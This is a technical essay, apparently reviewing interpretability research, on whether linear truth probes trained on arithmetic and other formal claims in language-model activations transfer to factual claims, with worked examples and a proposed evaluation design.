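The sums use the four basic operators, with division only where the result is whole. Because false results are only 1 to 10 too high or too low, a rough estimate can't show that "61 × 48 = 2,935" is false (the correct answer is 2,928), but checking the last digit can. This check catches nearly every false answer in addition, subtraction and multiplication except those off by exactly 10 in either direction, which are 2 of the 20 possible errors. It would have an AUROC of about 0.95 on its own, so a high score on one-operation sums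 doesn't show that the model completed the calculation.

Poulis and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. Most of the reported figures come from the 8B Llama. At each layer, they fitted a logistic regression probe to the last token's activation, training on 70 per cent of each dataset and testing on the rest.

A balanced set of written sums also stops a probe from succeeding by detecting difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that probes for predicting whether a model's reasoning will succeed rarely control for difficulty, although difficulty can also be read from activations.

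### When truth becomes readable

The probes were nearly perfect on plain facts from layer 4 of 32, and they became nearly perfect on negations, conjunctions and two-city counting in the early to middle layers. Truth in sums and in counting tasks with five or six cities became readable in much later layers. This fits the earlier finding that Llama3-8B assembles the answer to a sum only from about layer 16.

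Two-city counting belongs with the recall tasks because a model can do it without counting. To check that exactly two of two cities are in France, the model only has to confirm that both are, as in the conjunction task. Poulis and colleagues take the early scores as a sign that the model does this.

Arithmetic truth appears in later layers than factual truth, so the choice of layer matters. A researcher who chose a layer using only facts could pick one where the model has not yet computed the sums, then conclude that the two kinds of claim share nothing. The best layer varies less between similar tasks. In *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026), the best layers for three question-answering datasets were within about two layers of each other.

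### From sums to cities

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on one-operation sums had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three recall tasks. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the lowest of the three scores was at least about 0.87, so the probes must also have worked on negated city statements. A probe that only detected improbable text should have done badly on those statements, because Marks found that true negated statements about cities tend to be less probable than false ones, though in an older model.

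Shared wording can't explain the result either, since the sums and the city statements have almost no text in common except the full stop. Garg tested the effect of wording alone in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. A classifier trained on only the words and phrases of the number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, compared with 0.97 for the published probes in both the 13B and 70B models.

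Probes trained on plain city facts also transferred very well to the other two recall tasks. On that comparison, training on one-operation sums works nearly as well for this kind of fact as training on facts. However, all three recall tasks are about cities and countries, so the test covers only a narrow range of facts.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.96 can also miss many true statements. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth direction fitted to statements about cities and translations in Qwen3-32B had a median AUROC of 0.96 on held-out statements across 15 versions of the model. With a cutoff that misclassified 1 per cent of false statements as true, it recognised only half of the true ones. With a cutoff that misclassified 5 per cent, it recognised 76 per cent.

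Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to the recall tasks when the model received only the bare statement. An earlier version of the paper described transfer from arithmetic to facts as limited under this condition, and this is still true for sums with more than one operation.

Transfer in the reverse direction, from facts to sums, looks weaker. The paper shows these results in heatmaps and discusses them little, but its earlier version reports that, without an instruction, successful transfer was mostly limited to the recall tasks. Earlier studies had found better transfer in this direction, from trivia to a model's answers to one-step sums and from facts to number comparisons.

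Probes can transfer well from sums to facts even when they transfer poorly from facts to sums. Suppose that true and false sums differ by 1.5 along a shared truth feature, while true and false facts differ by 2.5 along that feature and by 4 along another feature that only facts have. If each feature has independent noise with standard deviation 1, a difference-of-means probe trained on sums has an AUROC of 0.96 on facts, higher than its 0.86 on sums. A probe trained on facts has an AUROC of only 0.71 on sums, because it gives most of its weight to the feature that sums lack.

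### Asking whether the statement is correct

Most earlier studies gave the model only the statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the final colon. With this prompt, the mean AUROC of one-operation probes on the recall tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Two-operation probes improved much more, to 0.96.

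The instruction changed the probes' directions as well as their scores. Probes trained with different instructions, one asking for "TRUE or FALSE" and another asking whether the model can judge the statement, pointed in similar directions, but all of them had low cosine similarity with probes trained on bare statements. Probes trained on bare sums also lost much of their accuracy when tested with the instruction, especially in the layers where arithmetic truth first becomes readable.

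Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence.", while keeping "Answer:", left transfer about the same as with no prompt.
- Keeping the question but dropping "Answer" gave directions close to those from bare statements.
- Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference.

So the effect requires both the question and the cue to answer it, which together put the probe at the point where the model is about to give its verdict. The probe may be detecting that verdict, which would take the same form for a claim about a sum as for one about a city. This would also explain why the truth of sums becomes readable at a later layer when the instruction is present, and why an instruction that mentions "the following arithmetic expression" transfers less well to facts, since it misdescribes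 a statement about Paris. Poulis and colleagues leave the relationship between a statement's truth and the model's output to future work.

If the probe detects the model's verdict, it will repeat the model's mistakes, and asking the model might work as well. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) tested a similar possibility on a model's answers. The study used mathematics and film questions to fit one direction to actual correctness and another to the model's judgement of correctness. It then applied both to general-knowledge questions, looking only at answers where the model's judgement was wrong. The judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.82. The correctness direction predicted actual correctness with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.49, below chance in all 16 tests, so it tended to agree with the model's mistaken judgement on these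 answers.

Changing the format of statements seems to matter less when no question about correctness is added, at least for factual statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes on bare factual statements and tested them on statements in chat format. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, and only their cutoff needed adjusting.

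The instruction helped arithmetic-trained probes in both Llama models, but in the two Gemma models it mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to the recall tasks.

### Where transfer breaks down

Probes trained on one-operation sums worked on unseen sums of the same kind, but did considerably worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. Probes trained on two-operation sums still did poorly on three-operation sums, with an AUROC of about 0.65 in the earlier version of the paper.

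Counting shows the same pattern. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city counting had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counting, while one trained on five-city counting reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find where the difficulty starts. Performance dropped at three cities, where the shortcut no longer works, and fell only a little further at four and five.

In the five-city task, truth can be partly read from the activations, but the transferred probe misses it. The activations for three-operation sums, which the probe was trained on, carry little information about truth. When Poulis and colleagues plotted the activations along the best direction at layer 25, true and false sums separated clearly only for one-operation sums and were mixed together for three-operation sums.

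The main boundary in these results is between claims that need one step and claims that need several. Probes trained on arithmetic worked on recalled facts. They failed on the harder counting tasks in all four models, with or without the instruction. Poulis and colleagues suggest that this limit may also explain why truth probes do worse on exam collections such as MMLU, but they did not test that.

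A model can hold an intermediate result that it can't use. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave six models sequences in which one item appeared several times among distractors. The models' immediate answers were right 10 to 48 per cent of the time. A readout of their activations was within one of the correct count more often than their answers were exactly right. The 8B Llama might likewise have an approximate count of German cities but no reliable signal of whether that count matches the number in the statement.

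### Hard sums and weak signals

Formal claims that people can't check are useful as training data only if the model's activations show whether they are true. Almost none meet that condition in the 8B Llama. Its activations clearly separate true from false arithmetic claims with one operation on numbers below 100, but no longer do so with three operations, which people can still easily check by hand.

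A probe trained on sums can work on facts even if the truth signal in sums is weak, because its score on facts depends on how accurately it finds the shared direction rather than on how well it does on sums. Suppose activations vary independently in 200 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and true and false facts differ by an average of 3 along a truth direction shared with sums. The table shows how well a difference-of-means probe trained on sums can do when true and false sums differ by less than 3 along that direction.

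| Difference between true and false sums | Best possible AUROC on sums | AUROC on facts, 700 training sums | AUROC on facts, 70,000 training sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With few examples, random variation between the training sums skews the probe's direction, especially when the signal is weak. More examples average that variation out. Poulis and colleagues used 700 training sums per task, but a program can produce millions. In principle, a probe trained on sums it can barely classify could therefore rank facts almost perfectly, provided the signal isn't zero.

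The example assumes that hard sums use the same truth direction as facts. The result for two-operation sums somewhat supports this. Their activations overlapped heavily when the model read bare statements, but the probe trained on them with the instruction reached 0.96 on the recall tasks. This isn't a clean test, because the instruction may also have separated the sums better. Repeating the experiment with a hundred times as many three-operation sums would be informative.

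### Easy-to-hard transfer in "quirky" models

An earlier experiment had more hopeful results on transfer to harder claims. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appears. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "37 + 15 = 62" true. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, five of them arithmetic, producing 96 quirky models.

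They ranked each dataset by difficulty and trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples. For most of the arithmetic, difficulty meant the size of the smaller number. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's examples, where the model's output is unreliable. Their measure of success was the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceil}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

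The best method was logistic regression on pairs of activations, one for each possible answer, which reached an AUROC of 0.79. The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between them.

Individual datasets are less encouraging for arithmetic. The last column below follows from the other three.

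| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The problem is clearest in modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113. The method recovered 73 per cent of the gap, but even a probe trained on correct labels scores only 0.60 on the hard cases, so the activations contain very little information about truth to recover. Factual tasks don't always do better, since the same method recovered only 40 per cent of the gap on a set of science questions.

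Mallen and colleagues trained and tested each probe within one dataset, so their results don't directly measure transfer from arithmetic to facts. Their setting was also easier in some respects, because they had fine-tuned the models to judge exactly these statements and every prompt ended where the model gives its verdict, much like the instructed prompts of Poulis and colleagues. The harder sums in their data have larger numbers but still only one operation.

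They also found that difference-of-means probes transferred from easy to hard examples better than ordinary linear classifiers did. Poulis and colleagues used only logistic regression, so another kind of probe might lose less performance from one operation to three.

They found that probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth when Bob's answers were wrong, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Probes can read arithmetic truth only in later layers. If the same thing happens in ordinary models, the layers that suit a probe trained on sums are also where it is most likely to reproduce the model's errors.

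Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give a further reason for caution about easy-to-hard results. They argue that the usual test datasets are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature, the training data are balanced, and every item has a definite answer that the model can give. They built datasets that lack each of these properties, and no technique they tried did reliably well on any of them. The tasks in Poulis and colleagues' study are balanced and have definite answers, and because they use fixed templates, few other features are likely to be as prominent as truth.

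### Statement length, the final token and model size

Statement length is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in probe performance on the city tasks. The conjunctions are longer than the two-city counting statements, and probes classify both almost perfectly. Adding a third city to the counting statements lengthens them by only one name but causes most of the drop.

The arithmetic tasks are harder to defend because each extra operation also allows larger answers. Multiplying two numbers below 100 gives at most 9,801, while three multiplications in a row could give more than 96 million. The false answers are still off by at most 10, so their relative error becomes much smaller. Problems that vary the number of operations but keep the answers in the same range would separate the effect of extra operations from the effect of larger answers.

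The result also depends on which token the probe reads. At the full stop after "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13", the model may not yet have compared its result with the 13, or it may represent the comparison at another token. Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal at the answer itself when the model had written the answer. So even if a probe can't separate true from false sums at the last token, the model may still represent which ones are correct.

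The four models have at most nine billion parameters each, and they had to judge each statement without writing out working. Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes transferred better in larger models, and easy-to-hard transfer in the quirky models also improved with capability. The two 2026 studies that fitted truth probes in larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, trained them on facts, so neither shows whether a probe trained on sums would work better in a larger model, or whether the limit would move from the second operation to the fifth.

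Written reasoning could make harder formal claims usable, since the model would no longer have to hold every intermediate result in its activations. In the counting study, turning on reasoning raised capacity by 64 and 113 per cent in two models, but left it unchanged in two others and lowered it by 40 per cent in one that ran out of its token budget while recounting.

Reasoning also does not necessarily make the signal more general. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested which activations from written reasoning led the model to the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Probes trained to recognise these activations in Llama-3.1-8B transferred better between arithmetic tasks than from arithmetic to other kinds of task. These probes predict whether an activation helps to solve a problem, not whether a statement is true.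 A direct test would train a truth probe on a reasoning model's final verdicts after long calculations, using machine-made labels, and then apply the probe to factual claims that the model has also reasoned about.

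## What labels on formal claims alone leave undecided

Poulis and colleagues could report an AUROC of 0.96 on city statements because they already knew which statements were true. A researcher with trusted labels only for formal claims can't compute that score for factual claims. Many probes fit the formal labels equally well but can rank factual claims very differently.

### Different probes, same formal labels

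Suppose each activation contains two numbers. The first represents truth in every kind of claim, and the second represents it only in formal claims. True formal claims are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). A probe with weights $w_g$ and $w_f$ on the two numbers gives true formal claims a score of $w_g + w_f$ and false ones $-(w_g + w_f)$, so it classifies every formal claim correctly whenever $w_g + w_f$ is positive.

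Factual claims average 1 on the general axis if true and −1 if false, with noise of standard deviation 1. On the formal axis they vary with standard deviation $s$, for reasons unrelated to their truth. The AUROC on factual claims is then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,w_g}{\sqrt{w_g^2 + s^2 w_f^2}}\right)$$

| Weights (general, formal) | AUROC on formal claims | Facts, $s = 0$ | Facts, $s = 1$ | Facts, $s = 3$ |
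|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 3) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The score of the probe that weights both axes equally falls from 0.92 to 0.67 as $s$ rises from 0 to 3. Testing on formal claims would not reveal this drop, because $s$ is a property of factual claims. The last probe in the table gets every formal claim right but tends to rank false factual claims above true ones.

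Ordinary training doesn't produce the general direction here. A difference-of-means probe has the direction (2, 2), the equal mixture. If formal claims also had independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each axis, the mixture would reach an AUROC of 0.98 on them, compared with 0.92 for the general direction alone. Collecting more formal labels wouldn't reverse that ranking.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could learn to recognize the animal or the background, and only a photo such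 as a cow in the desert would show which it had learned.

### Why the usual diagnostics don't help

Testing on held-out formal claims can't distinguish between the five probes, since they all score 1. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity that Ying and colleagues used requires a probe trained on labelled facts, and joint training requires labels in every domain the probe is meant to cover. Steering also requires labels, because Marks and Tegmark had to know which translations were true to tell whether an edit had worked.

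Researchers can use activations from unlabelled factual claims to compare two probes trained on formal claims. In the example, the Mahalanobis cosine between the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1 when $s$ is 0 but only 0.43 when $s$ is 3. A low value shows that the two probes rank factual claims differently, but not which is right.

The general axis would not stand out by showing two clear groups either. With averages of 1 and −1 and a noise of 1, true and false facts overlap so much that a plot of their scores has a single peak.

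### Number comparisons applied to claims that are hard to check

Canavan and colleagues ran the closest test of this situation. They trained a linear probe on larger_than, Marks and Tegmark's dataset of number comparisons, and applied it to harder material in base versions of Llama 3.1. They ran each prompt once with a positive answer appended and once with a negative one, then scored the difference between the two activations.

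One of their datasets, LIAR, consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the number-trained probe's output agreed more with the leaning labels than with the correctness ones. Most of the other methods, including those that use no labels, failed in the same way. The researchers suggest that these methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the model's activations.

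The probe did better at separating safe from malicious sequences of computer commands, with an AUROC of 0.87 in the 70B model but 0.67 in the 8B model. When at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no other method's AUROC exceeded 0.75, but the number-trained probe was unaffected because it never trained on commands. Some of the separation may come from style, however, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

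A third test mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good probe would give the opinions middling scores. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from differences among the mathematics solutions. At 50 per cent, a probe spreads its scores as widely on opinions as on mathematics. Every method trained without labels from the test domain stayed below 60 per cent.

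Work on verifiers, which are models trained to judge answers or chains of reasoning, also gives reason for caution. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter verifier on easy and medium geometry problems and used it to choose among sampled answers to hard ones. Accuracy was 42.9 per cent with a majority vote, 46.2 per cent with this verifier, and 53.4 per cent on average when the training data included hard problems. Even within one formal subject, training only on easier problems gave less than a third of the improvement over majority vote that training with hard problems gave.

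*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the problem. A verifier can learn to judge new reasoning from the distribution it trained on, but that alone doesn't make it reliable on a different one. The paper also constructs a case in which a verifier trained on too few labelled examples has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting faulty reasoning if it accepts at least half of the correct reasoning.

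### Varying the formal claims

Training on several different formal domains, such as arithmetic, logic and claims about programs, helps if each has its own private feature. Suppose there are $n$ domains, and factual claims vary with standard deviation 3 along each private feature. A difference-of-means probe trained on all the domains gives each private feature a weight of $1/n$, and its AUROC on factual claims is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{1 + 9/n})$. This is 0.67 for one domain, 0.78 for four and 0.84 for nine.

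Training on more formal domains won't help if all formal claims share a feature that factual claims lack, such as a signal that a calculation has checked out, because the probe will rely on that feature just as much. Zhang and colleagues' logic-trained probes worked on mathematics in larger models, but they could have been detecting either a general truth feature or one common to formal problems. Liu and colleagues improved transfer by training on 41 datasets, but nearly all of those were factual or linguistic. In preliminary tests, Canavan and colleagues found that adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets to the number comparisons made little difference.

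Pairing each statement with its negation removes a different kind of confound. A feature for whether the stated result matches the calculated one is positive for both "37 + 15 is 52" and "37 + 15 is not 52", although the second statement is false. Training on both versions cancels this feature, just as training on larger_than and smaller_than cancels number size, and negated sums are easy to label. But a feature for whether the model evaluates the whole statement as true, including the "not", changes sign along with truth. Pairing would not remove that feature even if it existed only for formal claims.

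The same pairs can help choose a layer. In Poulis and colleagues' tests, a researcher choosing by in-domain performance would have picked early layers, where probes trained on plain city statements gave reversed results on negations. A researcher with only formal labels could instead choose the layer where probes transfer best from plain to negated sums and between formal domains. This assumes that the same layer works for factual claims.

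Stability across layers is a less useful guide. Poulis and colleagues found that the directions for recalled facts changed sharply in the middle layers and then stabilized, while the directions for arithmetic stabilized much less clearly.

### Consistency on unlabelled factual claims

Contrast-consistent search can train on unlabeled factual claims because a claim and its negation should get opposite scores. In the two-number example, this helps if the noise on the formal axis depends on the topic. A claim about chemistry and its negation would then have the same value on that axis, and the probe could satisfy the consistency condition only by giving the axis little weight. It doesn't help if the noise reverses when the claim is negated, as a statement's political leaning often does.

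Canavan and colleagues tried this combination by adding the consistency penalty on the target data to the ordinary training penalty on number comparisons. They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 candidate directions, either random or from principal component analysis, and weighted each direction by its AUROC on number comparisons. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. On LIAR, only the ensembles built from principal components did not favour political leaning over correctness, but no method was reliable across all the datasets.

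Weighting candidates by their performance on formal claims also can't separate those that fit the formal labels equally well. Any improvement on factual claims must come from the choice of candidates in the ensemble, or from formal claims on which the candidates that work for factual claims happen to score better.

Searching for labels that are coherent according to the model also finds only what the model already represents prominently. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used this kind of search to try to recover a preference for poems that mention the sun. The search did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the task pointed the model to that preference.

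A consistency check is best used to reject directions. A direction that gives a claim and its negation the same score is not a truth direction, but one that gives them opposite scores might represent truth, popular opinion or a political stance. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about checks on a model's solutions. Failing a check of a necessary condition is evidence that a solution is wrong, but passing it shows only that the check found no error.

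### A few trusted factual labels

A few factual labels can be enough to choose between candidate probes that fit thousands of formal labels equally well. Lee and colleagues' method first trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but whose predictions on the unlabelled target data are as close to statistically independent as possible. It then asks for labels on the target items where the classifiers disagree most, and keeps the most accurate one. In tests where a misleading feature matched the labels perfectly, the method with four target labels beat two ways of fine-tuning on 128.

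The two-number example shows why so few claims are enough. With $s = 3$ and a cutoff of 0, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) give different labels to about 35 per cent of factual claims. The general probe is right on 81 per cent of those claims, so a researcher who checks one of them at random has an 81 per cent chance of choosing the better probe. With a majority vote, the chance rises to 95 per cent for five claims and 98 per cent for nine.

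This works only if one of the candidates is good. Lee and colleagues mostly used two candidates, on image and text classification, but a probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation can fit the same formal labels in far more ways. Choosing among more candidates takes more checked claims, especially when the best two are close in accuracy.

Easy facts may be enough to find a direction that works on harder ones, since Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements generally beat probes trained on exam questions at ranking exam answers. But on easy facts, a direction for common belief gives the same answers as a truth direction. Formal claims too hard for people to check can separate the two, so using both kinds of label rules out a direction that detects only belief or only formal truth. It doesn't rule out the sum of the two, which fits both sets of labels but would fail on a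 factual claim that most people get wrong.

### Asking for a verdict

In Poulis and colleagues' tests, probes trained on sums worked better on claims about cities when the prompt told the model to judge correctness. In the two-number example, this instruction would work by moving sums and facts onto a shared axis. This approach assumes that the model can classify the claims accurately. On sums with three operations, a probe trained and tested with the question "Is the following correct?" had an AUROC of only 0.59.

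On LIAR, Canavan and colleagues' prompt stated that the political statement was factually correct and asked whether this was true or false, yet most methods still followed political leaning. Statements about cities contain no such competing judgement, so the improvement Poulis and colleagues found may not extend to disputed claims.

### A test of transfer from formal to factual claims

A good test would keep every factual label hidden until the probe is final, to match the conditions a researcher would really face. The training set could contain sums, number comparisons, inferences with invented terms, and claims about what short programs return. Each claim would appear with its negation and, where possible, in digits, words and short sentences. The false versions should be generated in several ways, so that the probe can't identify them from the last digit or a single style of error. The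 researcher would choose the layer, the probe type and the sign of the direction using only formal claims, training on all but one formal domain and testing on the one left out.

The factual sets should cover unrelated subjects, because a test on cities alone might reveal only what sums share with geography. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three criteria for a truth probe that suit this purpose:

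- Correlation: the probe should do well on unseen examples of the kind it trained on.
- Generalisation: it should do about as well on other domains.
- Selectivity: it should not call a statement true or false when the statement is neither.

Statements about invented places test selectivity, and so do opinions.

The probe's score on each factual set should be compared with three others. The first is the score of a probe trained on other factual subjects, which is a fairer benchmark than a probe trained on the same set because, like the formal-claims probe, it is tested on unfamiliar claims. The second comes from the model's own probability of answering "true", which shows whether the probe adds anything beyond asking the model directly. The third is the score of a classifier trained only on the words of the formal claims, which sets a minimum the probe should beat.

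To control for how likely the text is, the researcher could measure the probability the model assigns to each statement and choose a set in which false statements are as probable as true ones. Negated statements help because the true ones are often improbable. Statements with a political leaning should also be balanced, with equal shares of true and false claims on each side.

Common belief needs its own set of claims, with truth and popularity varied separately.

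| | Most people believe it | Most people doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. | In botany, bananas are berries. |
| False | The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | Paris is in Japan. |

Comparing true claims that people doubt with false claims that they believe helps distinguish a truth probe from a probe for common belief. The truth probe would have an AUROC near 1, and the belief probe would have one near 0. Because reference works correct many famous misconceptions, a probe that detects what such works contain would also score near 1. That probe would have more difficulty with claims that experiments settled only after the model's training ended, but a failure on those claims may mean only that the model did not know the answer.

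The researcher must also choose the cutoff without using factual labels or assuming how many of the claims are true. One rule is to label a claim true if it scores higher than its negation. In the two-number example, the general probe labels 84 per cent of facts correctly with a cutoff of 0. Comparing each claim with its negation raises this to 92 per cent if the noise in the two is independent, whatever share of the claims is true. This rule requires a direction that scores negated claims correctly, which the researcher can check on sums.

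Researchers can use invented statements to set a margin for abstaining, because these statements have no correct answer. For example, the probe could give no label when its scores for a claim and its negation differ by less than the 95th percentile of the differences for invented pairs. The researcher would then report how many real claims get a label and how many of those labels are right. Invented names may simply be unusual input for the model, so the set used to choose the margin should also include real facts too obscure for the model to have learned.
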